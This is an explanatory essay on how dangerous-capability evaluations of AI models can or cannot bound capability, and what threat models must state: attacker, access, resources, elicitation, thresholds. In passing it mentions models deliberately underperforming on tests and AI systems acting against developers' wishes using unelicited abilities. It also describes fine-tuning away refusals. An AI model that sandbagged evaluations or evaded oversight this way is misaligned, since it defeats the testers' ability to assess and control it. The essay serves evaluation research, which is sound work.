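# What threat models must specify for guarantees from dangerous-capability evaluations

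## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation claim to show?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and AI systems that act on their own in ways people cannot stop. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections.

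A model that completes a dangerous task under test has the ability to do it. Developers have often concluded from a failed test that the model is too weak to be a danger. This is the inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. Whether a failed test can support that conclusion depends on which attackers the testers had in mind and how hard they tried to get the model to succeed.

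### Weights, prompts and refusals

Most of the models under test are language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. The text a user submits is called the prompt. The program contains a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later training needs far less computation. Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model through further training, for instance on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at reading scans.

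Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses may still have the knowledge needed to comply. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that removing a dangerous capability outright would be ideal but has so far proved elusive. Someone who holds the weights can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals or to make the model better at a harmful task, and both count as malicious fine-tuning. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with the skill and the computers can do this.

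People usually use a model through a larger system, as they used GPT-5 through ChatGPT. For longer tasks, developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for working, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. They also set an inference budget, which is the computation the model may use on a task, usually counted in tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes). Changing either can change what a model achieves, even if its weights stay the same. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", so the question of whether a model can do a task is incomplete unless it states the conditions.

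### From a named harm to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the usual procedure to four steps: work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that estimate its ability to do so, try to get the model to perform them, and act if it succeeds. Before acting, testers also need a threshold to compare the score with.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a cyber example of the procedure in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The harm is that a person without technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to evaluate at least the easiest scenarios, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that cannot enable even these is unlikely to pose a serious danger in other scenarios.

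Nobody can run this test on a working power grid, so testers use a proxy task, which is a safe, measurable substitute for the dangerous one. In cybersecurity, the proxy is commonly a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver must find a string of characters (the flag) hidden in a target system. Grading is quick because the solver either finds the flag or does not. Proxies are harder to design in biology, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among AI developers, describes several approaches. A company may compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already judged safe. It may test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique for a novice. At much greater expense, it may have novices carry out a simulation of a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and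 measure the difference.

Elicitation comes next. It is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task, by prompting, tools, extra compute or training. Goemans and colleagues describe its most demanding form as a cycle in which evaluators revise the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning against a set of practice tasks, stopping only when the spurious failures are gone and more work brings little improvement. Refusals would distort the measurement, so some developers keep a separate "helpful-only" version of the model for testing, trained to comply with requests instead of refusing harmful ones.

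The threshold determines which scores count as dangerous. In the infrastructure example, the model crosses it by raising a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To know what score that is, testers need to measure how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search. In biology, according to the Frontier Model Forum, companies may set the threshold at the performance of PhD-level experts. That choice assumes that people well below expert level do not pose an unacceptable risk.

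If a model falls below the threshold, the developer may release it without special protections against that harm. If the model is above the threshold, the developer may add safeguards, run more realistic tests or hold the model back. Many companies now write such rules into published safety frameworks.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A capability is what a model can do, as distinct from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system may therefore have a capability that it does not display on a given occasion.

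Formulas from psychological testing can express the difference between capability and propensity more exactly. A standard one gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that propensities need a different curve, and builds one by multiplying a rising S by a falling one, so that success is most likely when the propensity is in a middle band. One of its examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the certain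 $10, so both choose wrongly, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. Across six families of models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

For misuse, a model's capability matters more than its inclination, because the attacker supplies the intention. A model that never writes an attack program unprompted is still a risk if a determined user can get it to write a good one.

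Goemans and colleagues define inability as the system being unable to do the thing "even absent any safeguards". An argument from control is weaker on this point because it relies on the safeguards to stop the harm. In an argument from trustworthiness, the claim is that the system could do the harm but will consistently behave well. Readers of test scores can easily confuse these claims. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge, defence and harm separately, because one model may know hazardous facts and still refuse, while another may refuse most requests but give usable content on the few it answers. A tester who sees only refusals therefore learns something about the safeguards but very little about the underlying ability.

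Google DeepMind divides the work in the same way. Shah and colleagues use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming, in which a dedicated team attacks the protected system, to find out whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Ruling in and ruling out

A test can show that a model has a capability. If a model solves a capture-the-flag challenge even once, under conditions the testers recorded, then there is at least one way to elicit that performance, and later failures do not change this. But a success can make a model look more dangerous than it is, an error that usually leads to unnecessary caution. The same challenge may have been in the model's training data, and success on a proxy task is not the same as success at the real crime. Study organisers also remove obstacles that a criminal would face, such as obtaining materials or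 a laboratory.

Ruling a capability out is a much bigger claim, since it covers every way of using the model that an attacker might find, including ways the testers never tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical study of evaluation, states that behavioural tests give a lower bound on capability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the standard procedure nevertheless assumes, without saying so, that a model is safe if it does poorly on proxy tasks. This inference works only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, and a model that fails the proxy may still be able to do the dangerous task another way.

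*Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, sets out what a full inability argument requires. A red team lists the strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system, then designs proxy tasks that the system would have to master to carry out those strategies. The system must fail those tasks even after being fine-tuned on them. The argument also requires that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that the system will stay incapable as it learns or changes during deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the AI are. Only the failure on the proxy tasks is a test result, and the rest has to be supported by argument.

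Developers know that their own failure to cause harm with a model does not show that an outside attacker would fail too. Shah and colleagues call that inference naive because the attacker may put in much more effort. They still expect to use evaluations mainly to argue that a model lacks the capabilities for misuse and so needs no safeguards. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers at the time relied primarily on such inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected these arguments to stop being central as models crossed successive thresholds.

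Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This is a third verdict, in which a capability is neither ruled in nor ruled out, and careful testers will reach it often. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) went further and judged that tests at the time were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

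### Zero out of twenty

Suppose a testing team gives a language model 20 capture-the-flag tasks, and it solves none. The company announces that the model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Before accepting this, a reader would want to know a good deal more:

- How long did the model work on each task, and how large was its inference budget? A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a problem has not shown that the problem is beyond it.
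- How many attempts did it get? An attacker needs only one success and can usually try again.
- Which tools did it have? Without a way to run code, it had to guess what its own programs would do.
- Did anyone fine-tune it for this kind of work?
- Was it a helpful-only model, or did some of the 20 failures consist of refusals?
- Did it work alone, or with a person who could nudge it past a silly mistake?
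- How does a human beginner score on the same tasks? If apprentices also solve none, the tasks are too hard to detect apprentice-level help.
- Could the model have held back on purpose?

A model could also score zero by chance because there are so few tasks. If the 20 tasks were a random sample from a large pool, a model able to solve a tenth of that pool would still score zero about one time in eight (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Adding tasks would make this less likely, but it wouldn't correct for a missing tool or a budget that was too small, because every added task would have the same defect.

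The zero result is still decent evidence about an impatient amateur who uses the model much as the testers did, but the company's claim was about cyberattacks in general, by anyone.

### Where the term "threat model" comes from

Computer security has long used threat models to keep such claims from being too broad. A threat model, as used here, is a description, usually in ordinary prose, of who might cause the harm, with what access, resources and methods, and under what conditions. This is a different sense of "model" from an AI model, which is a program with weights. Goemans and colleagues use "risk model" for a closely related description, made up of a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target.

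*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for writers of Internet technical documents, gives a threat model two purposes, to name the threats that concern the designer and to put other threats explicitly out of scope. Rescorla's book *SSL and TLS* (2001) explains why designers need the second. Even an unbreakable safe does not protect papers from a camera hidden in the office when their owner takes them out to read. Nearly every system is vulnerable to something, and designers who try to counter every conceivable threat get stuck. Internet engineers therefore commonly assume that the attacker controls almost the whole network between two computers but not the computers themselves. A protocol that is secure under this assumption may be useless on a computer that already has a virus, and its designers say so in advance.

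The idea needs some adjustment for AI. In Internet security, the attacker works against the system that the designer wants to protect, whereas in a misuse evaluation the attacker uses the AI model as a tool to harm others. Some scenarios have no human attacker, because the worry is what an AI system might do on its own. The habit of writing down the assumed attacker before claiming security against that attacker still carries over.

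For the 20 cyber tasks, the company might state that its result covers people without hacking experience who use the released version through its own website, with ordinary tools and up to a fixed number of tokens per task. This is the result's declared scope, the set of attackers, elicitation methods and conditions it is stated to cover. The testers act as a stand-in attacker, a team or procedure meant to be at least as dangerous as the people it represents. Their score of zero could support a conditional bound, an upper limit on what the model can do that holds only within the declared scope and under stated assumptions. The most important assumption is the coverage assumption, that no attack in the declared scope does better than the tested ones by more than a stated margin. A criminal group that fine-tunes stolen weights falls outside this scope, so the company would need other evidence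 to make any claim about such a group.

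## Why does a failed test bound capability only for stated attacks?

The company whose model solved none of 20 hacking tasks knows how the model performed when the company's own testers ran it. Its announcement, however, is about what other people might do later with other methods. We can use some notation to state when a record of failures sets an upper limit on what the model can do.

### From tested attacks to an upper limit

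Let M be the model and let a be an attack, meaning one complete way of using the model to pursue a harmful goal, including the prompts, tools, inference budget, number of attempts and any fine-tuning. Let s(M, a) be the score M reaches under a, such as the percentage of hacking tasks it solves. Let A be a set of attacks, such as all those within a declared scope, and let C(M, A) be the highest score of any attack in A. The highest score matters more than the average because a determined attacker will look for the method that works best.

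Counting fine-tuning as part of the attack means that C(M, A) includes whatever an attacker in scope could turn M into. *What Lies Beyond Perception* instead treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent from the original. An evaluator can use either convention but should not switch between them by testing only the original weights and then making a claim about every model someone could build from them.

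Testers can try only some of the attacks in A. Call these T. The best score they see is C(M, T), and since every attack in T is also in A,

C(M, T) ≤ C(M, A).

Testing alone provides only a lower bound on a model's capability. If three attacks score 12%, 18% and 15%, the model can reach at least 18%, but a fourth attack might take it to 19% or to 90%.

The coverage assumption supplies the other side. It holds that no attack in A beats the best tested one by more than a margin e, or in symbols that s(M, a) ≤ C(M, T) + e for every a in A. It follows that

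C(M, T) ≤ C(M, A) ≤ C(M, T) + e.

With a margin of 10 percentage points, the best attack in scope scores between 18% and 28%. If the danger threshold is 40%, the company has an argument for release. With a margin of 25 points, the best attack could score as high as 43%, and the argument fails even though the test results are the same.

The deduction is short because its assumption, that no attack in A beats the best tested one by more than e, only restates the conclusion. The tests measure C(M, T), but the evaluators have to argue for e. Stating e is still worthwhile because it lets other people prove the company wrong. An attack in A that scores 35%, for example, would refute a bound of 28%. If the company doesn't specify the attacks, its claim is much weaker than it sounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation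 behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### Attacks outside the set

Suppose the bound of 28% is correct for amateurs who use the company's website, but a criminal group steals the weights and fine-tunes them. This attack is outside A, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Two models could get identical scores under every attack in A, and fine-tuning could still raise one to 20% and the other to 95%. No number of tests within A could show which of the two the company has built.

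A bound on a set of attacks therefore also holds for any subset, but not necessarily for a larger set. Bounds on two sets can also be combined by taking the higher one. If prompting attacks score at most 28% and fine-tuning attacks at most 30%, then no attack in either group scores above 30%. But an attack that fine-tunes the model and then puts it in a better scaffold belongs to neither group and could score above 30%.

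*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes a similar argument about successful tests. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or several narrow ones that depend on familiar interfaces, short tasks or overlap with its training data. Both explanations fit the results equally well, and testing a fifth subject does not help to choose between them. The evaluator has to vary the suspected condition or sample the cases of real interest. The 20 failed hacking tasks require the same approach, because a missing tool could explain the failures just as well as a lack of skill could.

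Researchers who study adversarial examples ran into these problems some years earlier. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer, often a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice. Many researchers published defences, and others soon broke most of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attribute much of this failure to poor evaluation. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of security is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the network's weights.

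They apply the same rule to critics. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size by one measure of distance, an attack whose changes are small by another measure is useful research but does not break the defence. Likewise, the thieves who fine-tune stolen weights have not refuted a claim about what amateurs can do through a website, though they may have shown that the claim was of little use.

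A company could abuse the rule by shrinking A, even to just the attacks it tried. Then e would be zero and the bound would be certain, but it would be useless to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues guard against this by asking that a threat model with a security purpose describe a realistic adversary. They also ask defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century.

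### Zero successes in 300 attempts

So far the scores have been exact numbers, but a language model may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers have to estimate its success rate from a sample of runs. This adds a second source of error, unrelated to untried attacks.

Suppose testers run one attack on one task 300 times, independently, and the model never succeeds. If its true chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. When no trial succeeds, the rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research arm of a security company, gives 299 as the exact number of trials without a success needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

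A 1% limit on the success rate applies to a single attempt. If the true rate is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of attempts, and how many trials without a success the testers would need to show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%.

| Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of at least one success at 1% per attempt | Clean trials needed to keep that chance below 5% |
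|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59 |
| 10 | 10% | 585 |
| 100 | 63% | 5,841 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 58,404 |

The testers need roughly 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker gets. The 300 clean trials do not rule out an attacker who succeeds 63% of the time, though the true rate could be zero. In the notation above, running a prompt once and running it 100 times are different attacks, so if the declared scope omits the number of attempts, it is unclear which attack the bound covers. It also matters whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone looking for a hidden flag knows at once when an attempt has worked, whereas a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols may not know which is right.

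The calculation also assumes that the 300 trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families of near-copies. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 trials count as about 158 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur acknowledges that this is only a rough guide, but assuming independence clearly makes the limit too low. An expert who sends 100 probes and adapts each one to the last reply has run only one trial, because a real repetition would mean starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

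Results from even 58,404 independent trials would apply only to the procedure that produced them. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers drew their sample, as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives dangerous help only with one unusual kind of request. An attacker who sends almost nothing else will nearly always succeed, even though a test with almost no requests of that kind will show no dangerous help.

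Random testing can miss a rare failure even when the failure is within the test's scope. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails one time in a billion with one that never fails. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, yet an adversary who searches for the failure may find it. Random sampling estimates an average, but C(M, A) is a maximum, which testers can approach only by searching for it.

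Clean results still have value, and Kaur wrote the paper partly to argue against people who think otherwise. Several public test suites have more than 299 prompts, so a clean result on them is good evidence against a harm that occurs once in 100 tries. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tries, meeting the same standard requires 29,956 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

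### Two fields that prove the missing step

Some guarantees cover attacks that nobody has tried. They also hold only for a stated set of attacks, but they rely on a proof instead of the assumption that the tested attacks cover that set.

One kind concerns image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and wrap it in a voting procedure. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The more one-sided the vote, the more an attacker has to change the picture to overturn it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label gets at least a share p₁ of the votes and no other label gets more than p₂, then no change smaller than

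R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, R is about 1.16. For comparison, a change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or shift 1,000 of them by about 3% of the scale.

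The proof shows that even the most easily fooled classifier that could have produced those votes keeps its answer under any change smaller than R. The guarantee therefore covers changes that no attacker has thought of. A second theorem shows that for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same votes would give a different answer. This is the argument from two look-alike models again, now with an exact boundary. The vote shares are estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance.

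The protection is also modest. On ImageNet, a large, standard photograph collection, the method could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures against changes up to 0.5, and for 12% against changes up to 3.0. Defences that rely on testing often look better, but Cohen and colleagues point out that such testing shows only that a particular attack found no weakness. Likewise, when a test fails to elicit a dangerous capability, evaluators can conclude only that the attack they tried did not find it.

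These guarantees cover less than the word "certified" may suggest. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes that limits on pixel changes are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates the picture or shifts it sideways. The certificate also concerns only whether the answer stays the same, so a classifier that gives every picture the same label would be certified on all of them, including those it mislabels. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) adds that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the radius a program reports may not be sound. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the work by arguing that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. That seems fair, as long as nobody assumes that meeting this requirement is enough to make a model secure.

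Cryptographers use a different kind of proof. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides it into four parts: a description of the system, a definition of the adversary, a statement of the assumptions (for instance, that factoring large numbers is hard), and an argument that any adversary who succeeds would show one of the assumptions to be false. If breaking the code would also give you a fast way to factor, and nobody can factor fast, then nobody can break the code. The argument applies to every method open to an adversary who fits the definition. Koblitz and Menezes, longtime critics of such proofs, call the proofs' meaning "conditional and contingent".

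The definition usually covers the messages an adversary can see or send. It usually leaves out the device that does the computing, as *Classical leakage resilience from fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2014) explains, so it also leaves out side channels, which are leaks through things like running time or power consumption. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) reports leaks of this kind in software for Kyber, an encryption scheme that had recently become a standard. In several versions, including the official reference code, the time some divisions took depended on secret data. The researchers used these timing differences to recover secret keys from two small processors, within minutes for one flaw and a few hours for the other. The maintainers quickly fixed the code. A proof that Kyber's mathematics is secure could be correct and still not cover this attack.

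Cryptographers can expand the set of attacks a proof covers by modelling the leaks. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes a common approach in which the proof assumes that an attacker learns which branch a program takes and which memory addresses it uses. Only some versions assume that arithmetic with a variable running time also leaks. A proof in the other versions would not rule out a leak through division, like the one the researchers found in Kyber.

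The system in the proof also has to be the system in use. Koblitz and Menezes describe a 2009 security proof for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. The devices exchange points on a curve and compare a short code to check that nobody has interfered. In the proof the code depended on both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only one. In 2018 two researchers showed that an intruder could change the other coordinate without affecting the code, and that a quarter of the time both devices would end up with the key zero. An AI company runs a similar risk if it tests one version of a model and makes its claim about another.

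### Why evaluators cannot borrow the proof

For a language model, no known theorem connects the score under one prompt with the score under a very different prompt. The set of attacks is also harder to define. The size of a change to a picture determines whether it falls within the radius, but "people without hacking experience" has no clear boundary. Evaluators have to support the step from T to A with evidence and argument, and the result can only be as strong as that support.

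Cryptographers also rely on unproved assumptions, and Koblitz and Menezes describe several that later failed. But many systems rely on the assumption that factoring is hard, and mathematicians have publicly tried to disprove it for decades. The coverage assumption for an AI model concerns one model and one round of tests, and outsiders may have had little or no chance to challenge it before the company relies on it.

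The best advice on arguing for a small margin again comes from the literature on adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to keep increasing the effort behind an attack until its success stops rising. If doubling the number of steps still makes the attack more successful, the evaluators stopped too early. They should also try different kinds of attack, because near-copies of one attack add little, and design new attacks for the particular defence they are testing.

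Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can do much the same. Suppose a team doubles its inference budget twice and the score goes from 16% to 18% to 18.5%. The gains are shrinking, so a margin of a few points looks reasonable for attackers whose budgets are not much larger. The team can't infer from this curve how a new tool or fine-tuning would change the score, so it would have to study those separately.

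A flat curve can also come from a faulty test. Some defences against adversarial examples hid the signal that attacks follow but left the weakness in place, and their designers wrongly took the failed attacks as evidence of security. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend removing the limit on how much an attack may change the input, since an attack that still fails sometimes without that limit must be faulty.

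The equivalent for a capability test is what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model already known to have the ability. If the testers cannot get the reference model to show it, their failure with the new model is poor evidence that the new model lacks it. They also need to know how often the procedure gives a positive result with an acceptable model. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign gets a positive result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single negative result shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable. If 85% of acceptable models also gave a positive result, the odds would shift only 1.5-fold. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate.

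### Can evaluations set upper bounds at all?

People who work on AI safety appear to disagree flatly about whether a failed test can bound what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say it cannot, and they do not expect more thorough testing to change that within the current approach. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, and that more training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with it could bring success where it failed before. A model can also learn from its prompt, so one that has mastered only some of the skills for a dangerous task, or that narrowly fails at every component, might improve enough to succeed while working on it.

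*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sets of attacks. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest when A contains every technique anyone may ever invent. Redwood Research analyzes only deployments in which the models and their environment stay fixed, and says a developer's test team probably cannot represent the whole machine-learning research community. If better techniques appear, the developer has to rerun the evaluation. This works only while the weights are secure, because nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

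Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what human attackers can get out of a model, which may be less than its full potential. In principle, evaluators can therefore assess the risk from an existing model if they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They might be, if they have advantages such as a helpful-only model or the freedom to fine-tune. In the notation used here, this amounts to accepting an upper bound on C(M, A) for a stated A, provided someone can justify the margin.

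Sources disagree about whether evaluations can reliably elicit a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that evaluations as they stood in 2024 would miss important routes to harm or fail to draw out what the models could do. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and allows for a safety margin to absorb some error. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's view. It treats a developer's result as a lower bound on capability, arguing that elicitation limits risk only under strong assumptions.

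The disagreement is more fundamental for AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes. Such a system could use abilities that no tester managed to elicit, so it would not be enough for testers to be better than human attackers at eliciting abilities. Redwood Research treats this as a separate and harder problem.

A third position replaces strict guarantees with forecasts. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote in a post on what it calls the "evals gap" that "absence of evidence is not (strict) evidence of absence". A strict guarantee would also have to hold against future elicitation techniques. A forecaster would estimate a 95% range for what the model could do if, say, an attacker spent $1 million improving it four years from now. If the top of that range crossed the danger threshold, the developer would treat the model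 as dangerous. The estimate would draw on trends in how scores rise with spending and on how far earlier forecasts had missed.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a mathematical model that helps show what such a forecast requires. The model ranks tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and takes the highest level detected as the estimate. It assumes the tests raise no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. In the simplest case, the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of severity, and the chance that the true level is more than g units above the estimate is exp(−kg). If k is 0.5, the estimate is about 2 units too low on average, and the true level is within about 6 units of it 95% of the time.

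This gives the coverage assumption a probability, so evaluators no longer have to defend it as certain. But they have to know k, and Bova and colleagues expect that the detection rate will usually be hard to measure accurately. It is likely to be hardest to measure for the most severe capabilities, because testers may have no model known to have them to check their tests against. Trends can also break when someone invents a better technique. A forecaster who finds no stable trend still learns that the margin should be wide, perhaps too wide to justify a release on these grounds.

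A developer that cannot defend any margin can still publish C(M, T). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends labeling it a lower bound and reporting the elicitation conditions, so that others know what the developer tested and what it left out.

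## What must the threat model state?

A developer that does claim an upper limit has to describe A, its set of attacks, clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether any given attack belongs to it. "Unsophisticated attackers" is too vague, because two careful readers could disagree about whether it includes a biology student with $5,000. Each vague or missing entry lets people apply the result to attackers nobody tested.

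### The model, the attacker and the harm

The threat model should first state the exact version of the model. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in academic AI evaluation turn a result about a particular model into a claim about AI in general. Even two versions of one product can differ. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a newer version had completed a practice network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, including the version released at launch, according to a news article by Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

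The testing company Irregular worded its conclusion about Beam, a model from the developer Reflection, more carefully. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual cyber tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the full attack scenarios. Irregular judged that Beam, "in its tested form", had made no important difference to the threat from cyberattacks. That phrase limits the conclusion to the version Irregular tested, so the conclusion does not cover a fine-tuned version.

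The threat model must also state the actor, which may be a person, a group, a state or the AI system. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions under pressures such as a deadline, the threat actor is the AI agent. If a developer leaves the actor out, readers may take a result about helping a human criminal as reassurance about a model that acts alone.

Human attackers also differ in ways that change the test. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes them by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One example is a radicalised microbiologist working alone in a shared university laboratory, with several months but less than $1,000 and little experience of AI. Another is a group of five criminals who are fluent with AI tools and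 have at least $50,000, but want results within a week and know little about their targets. A company might call both "moderately capable". The microbiologist already has the knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, using participants who have real expertise. For the criminals, the question is whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge. A model that does poorly on a test designed for one of these attackers could still be very useful to the other.

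The actor's goal determines which of a model's failures are reassuring. A saboteur may need to break into one particular power company, while a thief can try a thousand businesses and rob the weakest. So a model that fails against one well-protected network may be useless to the saboteur but still capable enough for the thief.

The description of the harm therefore has to include the target and its defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes an earlier test by the UK institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute said it could not be sure the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Likewise, a developer that reports a failure against strong defences should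 not rule out success against weak ones.

The developer should also state the threshold before testing. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for the scores that would rule a capability in or out and for whether the developer chose them in advance. Otherwise, a developer could see a score of 55% and then set the threshold for danger at 60%.

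### Access and resources

A threat model must state what access the attacker has, because access limits what they can do with the model. Someone with a chat window can only type messages, but through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model, the same person could build an agent that works for hours. Goemans and colleagues note that such an agent might achieve more than its builder could by chatting, and so needs a separate evaluation. A fine-tuning service lets customers change the model under the company's supervision, while anyone with downloaded or stolen weights can change it without supervision. A developer that does not specify access could use a test of its chat product to justify publishing the weights, which it cannot reverse.

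A threat model must describe the attacker's skill and money in numbers or concrete terms, so that readers can tell who is covered even if they think a different attacker matters more. Zhang finds that companies' safety policies often use labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without explaining them. The AI company Magic was more specific in 2024, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. A sample threat model from McCaslin and colleagues describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000.

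If a developer's threat model says only "terrorists", it leaves open a range of budgets that spans more than a thousandfold. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. But the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. A test that assumes a budget of $50,000 would cover nearly all the European plots but not Aum Shinrikyo's programme.

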